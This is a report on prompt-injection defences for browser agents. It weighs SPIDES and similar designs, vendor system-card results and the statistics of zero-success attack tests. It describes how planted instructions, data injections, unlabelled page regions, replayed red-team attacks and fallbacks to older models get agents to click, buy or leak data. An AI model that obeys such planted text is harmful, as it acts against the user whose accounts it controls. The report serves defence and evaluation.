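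UCM's overall attack success rate makes it look nearly as safe as SPIDES, mostly because only six of the 56 scenarios used data injection. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but around half of the data injections succeeded. If half of the scenarios had used data injection, the same results would have given UCM an overall rate of about 22% to 32%. The team also tested its own extension of UCM, which keeps the quarantined model's answers hidden. Like SPIDES, this version blocked every attack, but it completed fewer tasks.

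SPIDES's effect on task completion varies by model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 86% of tasks, compared with 91% for the unprotected agent. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it completed 77%, compared with 88%. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, 67% compared with 58%. Safety filters had refused some tasks that exposed login details or phishing messages to the model, and masking that material avoided some of those refusals. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, a little over twice as much as the unprotected agent.

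### Why this zero is different

SOPGuard's score of 0.00 on its own benchmark means that none of the attacks tried succeeded. A different attack might have led the model to assign the wrong labels. SPIDES aims to guarantee zero successful attacks through rules enforced outside the model, as long as its stated assumptions hold.

However persuasive an attacker's review is, the main model never receives it while it is hidden. If the agent reveals it, ordinary code marks the conversation as untrusted, whatever the review contains, and clicking "Buy" then needs approval. Better wording therefore doesn't help the attacker. More attempts don't help either, because the attacker in the test already had complete control of the model's response.

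The 50 scenarios with planted instructions are therefore closer to a check that the software follows its own rules, and it would be a mistake to use them to estimate how often attacks get past SPIDES. The check is still worth doing, because software often breaks its own rules. Playwright, the program that turns pages into text for the agent, tends to merge neighbouring parts of a page. A simple conversion could have put a stranger's words under the shop's label, so the team had to modify Playwright to keep them separate. The rules also cover the six data injections, but those tests are weaker evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, because the attacker had to fool a real model.

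SPIDES assumes that filling in a field on a website has no consequences until someone submits it. In the recovery-email scenario, SPIDES let the agent type the address into the public profile, because the address and the profile were on the same origin, and stopped the attack only when the agent tried to click "Save changes". A site that saves text as the user types might not require a click that SPIDES could block.

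### Who labels the web?

The design needs correct labels on every trusted site. SPIDES treats any part of a page as trusted and public if neither it nor anything around it has a label. This default saves operators a lot of work, but it makes a forgotten label dangerous. If a shop added a box for customers' questions and didn't label it, the agent would treat strangers' text as trusted.

Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of one such mistake in UCM by marking the text that carried the attack as trusted. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6% of runs (±5 percentage points). That is still below the 17% for an unprotected agent, but much of the reason is that the model resisted most of the attacks even without UCM. In MicroNet, where the model always follows a planted instruction that reaches it, the same mistake would have let far more attacks succeed.

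The amount of labelling looks manageable. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to pick out all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write such rules from the structure of each page, with the text removed so that an attacker couldn't influence the result. The model missed none of the untrusted groups on Reddit, but 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Its rules would give a site's developers a good first draft, but they leave too many gaps to be the sole basis for a guarantee.

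Zverev and colleagues concede that keeping labels up to date on changing pages takes effort, but argue that most operators would not face significant extra work because the labels resemble the accessibility information that many sites already provide. The comparison seems fair for effort but is less reassuring about accuracy. Attackers would look for mistakes in security labels, whereas a mistake in accessibility information gives nobody access to the user's account. SPIDES also needs information about who may read each piece of private data, which most web developers have not had to consider before.

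If the user's list of trusted sites leaves out their bank, SPIDES treats the account page as public and applies the weaker checks to clicks there. If the list includes a dishonest site, the site's operator can label hostile text as trusted. SPIDES relies on users listing every site where they have an account, but few people keep such a list. Zverev and colleagues suggest starting from public databases of reputable sites. That could cover a lot of browsing, since half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, according to a study that Nikolić and colleagues cite.

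Even an honest, well-labelled site can have a security hole. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code to run inside someone else's page, where it could rewrite the labels. Compromised code from a supplier could do the same. Zverev and colleagues leave these attacks to existing defences, which is reasonable, but it leaves SPIDES exposed to any attacks those defences miss.

### A user who is never wrong

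SPIDES's record of zero successful attacks also depends on the person approving its exceptions. The test had no human users, and the attack runs simulated an ideal one who refused every request the attacker had influenced. For data injection, another model decided whether the attacker's text had influenced the action. A real user would not know which text came from an attacker.

Real people are much worse at this. In Anthropic's coding study, only 13.6% of testers stopped a plainly dangerous command, and the share was even lower among those who had seen many requests. Approving a program's commands is different from approving a click in a shop, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. But if SPIDES's users did no better, and every attack led to exactly one request, about 86% of the attacks would succeed. The real figure should be lower, because some planted text would stay hidden and never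 lead to a request, and an attack that needs several clicks gives the user several chances to refuse.

At an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see about 18 approval requests a day. Almost all of them would be harmless, so that person could easily get into the habit of clicking "approve" without reading.

SOPGuard asked for approval far less often, but it failed to stop many of the attacks. For a fairer comparison, Zverev and colleagues added approval requests to the other defences until all offered the same guarantees. With a limit of eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model. This suggests that SPIDES's requests are fairly well targeted, given how much protection they provide.

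With ceLLMate, the user decides once at the start, before the agent has read anything hostile, but has to judge a list of permissions instead of a particular purchase. SPIDES shows the user the actual purchase, but a request to pay a false invoice can look exactly like a request to pay a real one.

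## Which results of zero successful attacks have been reported, and what did each count?

SPIDES's zero follows from the system's rules, while the zeros that browser makers publish mostly mean that none of the attacks tried succeeded. The value of such a result depends on which attacks the testers used, how many tries they allowed, which defences were on and what they counted as a success. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed series of browser tests, but nearly all of these conditions changed from one test to the next.

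### The first zero, and a test without one

Anthropic first reported a 0% attack success rate for a browser agent in August 2025, when it released Claude for Chrome as a research preview. New safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to 0% on a set of tests covering four kinds of attack specific to browsers. On a larger set of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the safeguards and 11.2% with them.

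Anthropic did not say how many cases the smaller set contained. Five successes in 14 tries would give 35.7%, so the set may have been tiny. The same safeguards still let through about one attack in nine on the larger set, so the zero result, which covers four kinds of attack, is a poor guide to how well the extension resists attacks overall.

None of the results Anthropic published in November 2025 was zero. With the improved safeguards, 1.4% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and between 1.9% and 2.4% against the other three models. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% is about 30 to 45 successful attacks.

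Anthropic gave only the share of attempts that succeeded, so readers can't tell how the successes were spread across environments. They could all have come from one badly defended environment, or most environments could have had at least one successful attack in the 100 attempts allowed at each, which would be much worse for anyone facing a persistent attacker.

By February 2026, Anthropic reported on coding, computer use and browser use separately in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that zero successful attacks in one setting implies little about another. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical desktop with safeguards on, the attacker's success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

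### Claude Opus 5 and the 129 scenarios

The report of zero successful attacks that attracted the most attention appeared in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser scenarios that it had kept out of training, with ten attempts at each. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product that can use a browser. The testers chose scenarios in which the agent would always see the attack, and a program in each environment checked whether the attack succeeded.

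Each model ran once with no safeguards and once with auto mode, which adds a probe on what the agent reads and a classifier on what it does. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning, or "thinking", switched on:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
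| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

The effect of auto mode is clearest for Mythos 5. Without safeguards, about 380 of roughly 1,290 attempts against it succeeded, with at least one success in more than half of the scenarios. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 was even easier to attack without safeguards, but only one attempt against it succeeded with auto mode.

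Opus 5 resisted most of the attacks by itself, a large improvement on Opus 4.8. But with auto mode on, models that were easy to fool scored almost the same as models that were hard to fool, so the zero is mainly due to auto mode rather than Opus 5.

The gap between the models also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. About 12 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 without safeguards, a quarter of the roughly 48 that succeeded against Opus 5. But the 12 were spread over nine scenarios, while the 48 were concentrated in 11, so the models differ by only two scenarios. Opus 5 would therefore be a much easier target for an attacker who gets one try, but only slightly easier for one who gets ten.

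The table has no results for Claude Cowork with auto mode off. Anthropic says Cowork always runs the probe, so the version with no safeguards doesn't exist as a product. It left out the version with only the probe because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. Someone who used Cowork without auto mode in July would have had a risk somewhere between the two, but the table doesn't show where. It also doesn't show how much the probe and the classifier each contributed. Anthropic says the two layers are built to "fail independently", but testing that would require separate results for each.

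The browser table also doesn't show how many of the user's tasks the agents finished, so some attacks could have failed only because the agent stopped early. Early stopping probably explains little of the result, since auto mode's classifier rarely blocked ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests on Claude Code. Those were programming sessions, though, and web pages might cause more false alarms.

### Did the attacker adapt?

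In the July card, Anthropic calls the browser test an "internal adaptive evaluation" and places it in the part about attackers who refine their attacks after interacting with the model. In the caption of the browser table, however, Anthropic attributes the attacks to professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In the main text, it also mentions scenarios that already "contain high-quality attacks".

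These descriptions could fit two different tests. The red-teamers may have worked on Opus 5 while auto mode was running and changed their attacks each time one failed, which would have been a demanding test. Or they may have written the attacks earlier, against another model, and Anthropic then ran the finished attacks on Opus 5. In that case, the attackers adapted to a different system from the one that scored zero. It is also unclear whether ten attempts means ten different attacks or ten runs of the same one.

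Anthropic clarified part of this in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For the browser test, it generated the attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Anthropic no longer calls this test adaptive, and it now describes attackers as refining their attacks only in the coding and computer-use tests.

The September test had 110 scenarios instead of 129, so this account may not cover every attack used in July, but it is still the most likely explanation of the July wording. If it is right, both zeros come from a nearly static test. Anthropic does not say whether auto mode was on when the testers worked against Opus 4.7. If it was off, the testers were trying to get past only the model, not auto mode. In the same card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

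The attacks were strong enough to succeed in more than half of the scenarios against two recent models in July. Auto mode also stopped all 720 attempts in the separate test by Trajectory Labs, so its good results don't depend on one set of attacks. However, the browser tests didn't include an attacker who sees auto mode block an attack and tries something else. Earlier system cards included a live bug bounty in which participants attacked the newest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

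### A smaller set and lower rates

The September test again used Claude Cowork and ten attempts per scenario. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 across ten scenarios, a rate of 2.64%.

Two of these models had also been in the July test. Without safeguards, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 3.70% to 2.09% for Opus 5 and from 0.93% to 0.28% for Sonnet 5. These drops aren't evidence of progress, because the new test had 19 fewer scenarios and Anthropic for the first time let some requests pass to an older model, as happens in its products.

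The discrepancy between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is larger. They share an underlying model, and in their June 2026 system card Anthropic treats Mythos 5's results on attacks against agents as applying to Fable 5 "by extension". Yet without safeguards against prompt injection, Mythos 5 lost 71 of 129 scenarios in July and Fable 5 lost only 18 of 110 in September. The removal of 19 scenarios can't explain this, because even if Mythos 5 had lost all 19, it also lost 52 others. The attacks, the agent's settings or the classifiers around Fable 5 must account for the rest, and Anthropic doesn't explain which in either card.

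In the July results without thinking, attacks on Opus 5 with no safeguards succeeded in 15 scenarios. It is unclear what those runs measured, because Anthropic says in the September card that Claude Cowork, where they took place, has no way to turn thinking off. Anthropic now reports browser results only with thinking for that reason. It does report that a mistake with this setting affected earlier coding and computer-use tests, where some runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact used it.

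The table shows how much changed over the series. It uses the newest model in each test where Anthropic reported several.

| Test | Product | Test set | Tries allowed | Success rate without safeguards | Success rate with the best safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, main set | Claude for Chrome | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025, smaller set | Claude for Chrome | Four kinds of attack | Not stated | 35.7% | 0% |
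| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Claude for Chrome | Number of environments not stated | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
| July 2026, Opus 5 | Claude Cowork | 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts | 0% of attempts |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | Claude Cowork | 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts | 0% of attempts |

The fall from 11.2% to zero in the last column is an unreliable measure of progress because it compares results from different tests. Some of the progress is surely real, because within each test the newer safeguards did much better than none. But the same kind of comparison would also suggest that Anthropic's Opus models became four times easier to attack, from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in July 2026. A more plausible explanation is that the July attacks were better. In November, Anthropic wrote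 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, and its July attacks came from professionals. If those attacks were developed on Opus 4.7, they may also have been especially well suited to Opus 4.8.

### When an older model answers

The older model that takes over some requests mattered a good deal. Fable 5.1 has classifiers meant to stop people from misusing it for cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Opus 4.8 answers instead when the cyber classifier is triggered, and Opus 5 does when the biology classifier is triggered.

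In the September browser test without safeguards against prompt injection, Anthropic found that sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts and to Opus 5 in 5%. Those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, and 20 of the 21 were against Opus 4.8. With about 1,100 attempts in total, the approximate success rates were:

- 17% when the session fell back to Opus 4.8 (20 of about 121)
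- 2% when it fell back to Opus 5 (1 of about 55)
- 0.9% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session (8 of about 924)

The attacks themselves may explain some of the difference, because those that set off a cyber classifier are not a random sample and could have been harder to resist. But Opus 4.8 also did worst in the July test, and the description of that test doesn't suggest that attacks were sorted this way. The one success against Fable 5 with auto mode on also came after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand, found that all were in low-severity scenarios, and says it is working on the problem.

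Fallbacks did not visibly raise the attack success rate on another test in the same card, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The risk from a fallback therefore depends on the attacks and the setting, and Opus 4.8 handled the browser attacks badly.

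A result published under Fable 5.1's name is therefore partly a result about two other models. Someone who picks Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection could be relying on Opus 4.8 without choosing it. This happened in about one in nine test attempts. Ordinary browsing probably triggers the cyber classifier less often than pages written by red-teamers do, but the card does not include a rate for it.

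Anthropic has released two newer models since. In the system card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model simply as more resistant than Opus 5. On tests where no attack had succeeded against Opus 5, Opus 5.5 could not do better, and "similar" could mean either zero again or an occasional successful attack.

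Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two new models again share an underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A result of zero successful attacks on Fable 5.1 does not apply to Fable 5.2, because the model has changed. Any change in what triggers a fallback would also change the result.

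### Replaying 649 attacks on OpenClaw

Academic researchers have also reported zero successes in a counted set of attacks. A 2026 study tested privilege separation in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that use many tools. The researchers took attacks on an email assistant from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft benchmark, and kept the 649 that succeeded against an ordinary OpenClaw agent. They then replayed those attacks against a version in which one agent reads the email and passes only a structured summary to a second agent, which has the tools for taking action. None of the 649 succeeded.

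The researchers also tested the two parts of the defence separately. Splitting the agent in two without the structured format let two attacks through, while using the format with a single agent let 92 through. The split therefore provided most of the protection, as Willison's proposal for two models would suggest, and adding the format to it reduced the number of successful attacks from two to zero.

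The test included only attacks that worked on the undefended agent, so the success rate for all 649 fell from 100% to zero when the defence was added. This is a good way to show that a defence stops attacks that would otherwise cause harm. But the attackers were trying to fool a single assistant that reads an email and acts on it, so they had no reason to write text that would still mislead a second agent after a first had summarised it. Anthropic's September browser test worked in much the same way, replaying attacks developed on one target against another.

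Splitting the work between two agents gives OpenClaw some protection that doesn't depend on the choice of attacks, because the agent that reads the email can't use the other agent's tools. But false data can still pass from one agent to the other, as with Willison's two models, and replaying attacks that were written to give orders barely tests for this.

### What other companies publish

Anthropic gives results for its browser agents with and without safeguards, and in 2026 it reported successful attacks both as a share of attempts and as a number of scenarios. We can see most of the problems described above only because Anthropic published that detail. Its competitors have also published useful figures, but those figures measure other things.

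OpenAI's figure of under 4% for GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 is for the model alone. To its credit, OpenAI also published the model's worse results on harder tests. But Atlas users would want to know how often attacks get past the model and the safeguards together, and OpenAI's December 2025 announcement about Atlas didn't give that figure.

Google published attack results for Gemini as a model in Shi and colleagues' 2025 paper. In December 2025 it described the layers of protection around the agent in Chrome and what each is for, but it did not give an attack success rate for the whole system. Perplexity has reported that its BrowseSafe filter misses 15.9% of malicious pages. This is not the success rate of attacks on Comet, because an attack that gets past the filter may still fail against the model behind it.

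These figures can't be used to rank the products because OpenAI's 4% comes from an automated attacker working on a bare model, while Anthropic's 0% comes from replayed attacks on a model with auto mode. A company that published nothing might have a safer browser than either. Publishing the figures is still useful because it lets outsiders check for problems and see what the company chose to measure.

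Gray Swan's IPI benchmark comes closer to a fair comparison because it uses the same attacks on models from different companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. In the July card, Anthropic reports a 2.0% chance that an attacker would succeed against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran through their public services and may have had some, which if anything would favour them.

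The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and has no separate category for browsers. Its results also change when its contents change. Gray Swan expanded it from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in the July card to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in September. In the new version, Anthropic reports 4.8% for Opus 5, more than twice the earlier figure, although some of the model's requests now also went to an older model. The best result from another company was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

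The September comparison excludes models that contestants had attacked in the competitions that supplied the benchmark's attacks. Anthropic explains that such models usually do worse because contestants tailor attacks to them. Excluding them is sensible, and the same reasoning applies to the reports of zero successful browser attacks. If attacks work best on the model they were developed against, attacks developed on Opus 4.7 will tend to make newer models look safer than attacks developed on those newer models would.

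### "May have solved"

Within days of the Opus 5 card's release, some coverage claimed much more than the card did. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the problem the biggest security flaw in AI agents. The article was more careful than its headline. It explained that the result of zero successful attacks required auto mode, gave the 3.7% rate without it, and noted that Sonnet 5 had done better than Opus 5 without safeguards.

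Anthropic's claim in the card is narrower than the headline, which presented a result about one set of attacks as a statement about prompt injection in general. Anthropic writes that no attack succeeded across the 129 scenarios with auto mode on, and calls Opus 5 its most robust model in the Opus class. It also says that preventing prompt injection remains one of its highest priorities. In November 2025, when the best rate was 1.4%, Anthropic said explicitly that it was not claiming to have solved the problem.

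Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic employee, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", which is a broader claim than the browser table supports. The claim was true on the IPI benchmark in the July card. But Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Opus 5 by either measure in the browser test without safeguards, and again in September.

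## What can zero successes in a small test show statistically?

A test can end with zero successful attacks even when the true attack success rate is above zero. If attacks succeeded in 1% of scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would have about a 27% chance of finding no successes. Statisticians have a standard method for calculating how high the true rate could be after such a result. Much of the writing on it comes from medicine, where doctors often interpret a small number of cases in which nothing went wrong.

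### The upper bound

Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of a successful attack, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. The attack fails in one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and in all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a run of *n* failures becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that run has only a 5% chance:

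(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 129 trials with zero successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 2.3%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would end with zero successes. At 99% confidence, the bound is 3.5%.

After zero successes in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends it for more than 30 trials, though even at 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with the exact 14%.

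*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from the 1983 paper. An injected dye used in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new dye has such a reaction. The upper bound for the new dye is 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's known rate. If the two dyes were equally risky, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would still be 78%, so this result is not evidence that the new dye is safer.

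Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. Some of the surgeons had already recommended their technique as the method of choice.

The table gives the upper bound for tests of several sizes, assuming independent trials and no successes.

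| Trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* | Test of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 21% | Anthropic's computer-use scenarios, July 2026 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | Anthropic's coding scenarios, July 2026 |
| 56 | 5.2% | 5.4% | SPIDES's MicroNet scenarios |
| 129 | 2.3% | 2.3% | Anthropic's browser scenarios, July 2026 |
| 649 | 0.46% | 0.46% | Attacks replayed on OpenClaw |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% | None, shown for scale |

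Some attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in both the computer-use and coding tests, so those two rows show only what zero successes would have meant. The first row may also apply to the smaller test set from August 2025, on which Claude for Chrome had a 0% attack success rate. At the 11.2% rate from the larger set, a test of 14 cases would produce zero successes about one time in five, so the two results may not conflict.

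### Error bars that vanish at zero

AI developers usually calculate error bars another way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic, recommends reporting a standard error with every test score. For a test in which each trial either succeeds or fails, with *s* as the share that succeed, the standard error is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

and the 95% error bar extends about two standard errors either side of the score. When *s* is zero, so is the standard error. The formula then gives 0% ± 0% whether the test had 14 trials or 15,000.

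Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using this formula on small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula when there are many independent trials.) They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true scores and checked how often each kind of error bar contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% error bars contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with a starting assumption about the rate. They consider the exact method used for the table somewhat too cautious in general. The exact and Bayesian methods give nearly the same upper bound when there are zero successes. If every rate from 0% to 100% is assumed equally likely beforehand,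 the Bayesian bound for 129 trials is 2.28%, against 2.30% from the exact formula.

Anthropic's browser table for Opus 5 has no error bars, and according to its caption, the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error. Readers can calculate upper bounds for the zero scores, but they first have to decide what to count as a trial.

### Zeros that follow from rules

The upper bound doesn't apply when a defence is designed toAllow no successes, so the 5.2% in the table is not a limit on how many attacks might get past SPIDES. The formula assumes that each attack has some chance of succeeding and that a zero could be luck, while SPIDES relies on fixed rules. If the rules and labels are correct, the true success rate for the actions they cover is zero, however many scenarios the team runs. But an attack that exploits a missing label may work every time.

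In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated a system in which software outside the model checks each proposed action. Their strictest checker let through no severe actions, even when the model always obeyed the attacker. It still let through less severe ones in 23% of episodes, because its rules allowed them. Of 33 attack variants that could do harm, a simple checker would have admitted 18 and the strictest one. Someone assessing a zero from such a checker should look for mistakes in its rules and code, because running the same scenarios more often won't reveal them.

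### Why ten attempts at 129 scenarios are not 1,290 trials

The browser test for Opus 5 allowed ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, or about 1,290 attempts in total. If the attempts were all independent, the upper bound would fall from 2.3% to 0.23%.

The results without safeguards show that they were not independent. In that run, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had an independent 3.70% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would have been

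1 − 0.963¹⁰ ≈ 31%,

and the attacks would have broken about 40 of the 129 scenarios. They broke 11. A few scenarios were easy to break, and the rest withstood all ten attempts.

Anthropic's computer-use test is a more extreme case. It had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success, but all the successes came from one scenario. The 2,600 failed attempts in the other 13 scenarios cover only 13 situations.

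Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if all the attempts at a scenario have the same result. With *m* attempts per scenario, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would measure the average with the same precision. With ten attempts per scenario, the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to 1,290 independent trials if ρ = 0, but only 129 if ρ = 1.

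Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well this kind of calculation predicts the spread of real AI test scores. On a test of 100 maths problems, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The textbook formula underestimated this increase by 13% to 21%, mainly because it doesn't account for the limited supply of templates. A version that did was accurate to within a few percent. On a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, tasks from the same repository were much less alike than maths problems from the same template, with a ρ of about 0.03.

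Clustering varies a lot between tests. Miller found that accounting for it tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, which makes those questions worth only about 1,000 independent ones. An agent's results on repeated trials of the same task are often strongly correlated. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, found a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot, so it bases its error bars on whole tasks instead of single trials.

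Without safeguards, about 48 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, in 11 scenarios. Anthropic doesn't give the number for each scenario, but the possible ways of dividing the successes among them put ρ between about 0.36 and 0.83. The 1,290 attempts would then be equivalent to roughly 150 to 305 independent trials. If attempts were equally clustered with auto mode on, the upper bound would be about 1% to 2%. This is only a rough estimate, because the design effect describes the precision of an average and auto mode may have changed the clustering.

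The run with auto mode gives no estimate of ρ, because every attempt failed and the results therefore don't vary. For the same reason, Miller's formula for clustered standard errors gives zero. When a test has too few sources to estimate ρ, Qiu recommends estimating it from other data, and the run without safeguards is the obvious choice here.

The two simplest readings of the zero are therefore:

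- **0.23% of attempts**, if all 1,290 attempts were independent.
- **2.3% of scenarios**, if each scenario counts as one trial.

The second is safer because it covers a success on any of the ten attempts, however similar those attempts were. It also limits the average success rate of single attempts, which can't be higher than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Even this reading assumes that the 129 scenarios were independent. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them share a website, a type of task or an author. If several are variations on one idea, the effective number of trials is below 129 and the upper bound is above 2.3%.

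Other reports of zero successful attacks have the same problem. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports "complete mitigation" across 400 evaluations, but these covered only 55 types of attack. Counting every evaluation as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the attack success rate, while counting only the types gives 5.3%. The 649 attacks on OpenClaw might also count as fewer than 649 independent trials if many were variants of the same few attacks.

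Repeated attempts still help find attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that works one time in 100 has about a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a defence can look safe in a scenario after ten attempts and fail later. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise warns that finding no failures in a few samples doesn't establish reliability under sustained use. Repeated attempts show how reliably a defence holds in each scenario, but more scenarios are needed to show how widely it works.

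### Repeated exposure

A small chance of success per malicious page can add up for an agent that meets many of them. If each page has an independent chance *p* of a successful attack, the chance of at least one success in *k* pages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The table applies this to the two upper bounds from the Opus 5 test. It treats each page as one trial, so the 2.3% column uses the rate for a ten-attempt scenario as if it were the rate for a single page.

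| Malicious pages met | Chance of at least one success if the rate is 2.3% | Chance if the rate is 0.23% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 90% | 21% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 50% |

The chance of at least one successful attack reaches 50% after about 30 malicious pages at the higher rate and about 300 at the lower one. Both rates are upper bounds, so reaching that chance could take many more pages, and these figures do not predict that auto mode will fail within 30. The true rate could be a hundredth of either bound, or zero, and the test would probably still have recorded no successes.

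The number of injections an agent meets also differs enormously between users. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent visiting random pages would meet 30 injections in about three million pages. Someone who receives one hostile email a day would reach 30 in a month. If those emails all repeated the same failed attack, they would not be independent, and the real chance of a success would be lower than the figure in the table.

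An upper bound that might satisfy one user could still worry the maker of a popular agent, because its users together visit so many pages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people each have an agent read 100 pages a day, and one page in 100,000 is malicious. The agents would meet 1,000 malicious pages a day. An upper bound of 2.3% would allow up to 23 successful attacks daily, and 0.23% would allow two or three.

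### An upper bound is not an estimate

Using an upper bound as if it were the likely rate can seem cautious and still understate a risk, as an example from Winkler and colleagues shows. A newborn called Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. The test had correctly come back negative for about 13,000 babies before her. The rule of three puts its false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and using that figure gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With the researchers' best estimate of the rate, about 0.007%, her chance was 5.3%, about three times as high.

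A company could make a similar mistake with browser agents. If it assumed that auto mode lets through 2.3% of attacks, it might switch to a worse defence that had been tested on more attacks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism, so the result no longer corresponds to the stated 95% confidence. Adding separate bounds for email, shopping and banking would cause this problem.

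A result of zero doesn't give a good estimate of the true rate by itself, because the estimate depends heavily on what seemed plausible before the test. For the new dye, Winkler and colleagues started from the old dye's record and calculated an expected risk of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. Starting assumptions that are supposed to be neutral gave limits from nearly zero to 1.8%.

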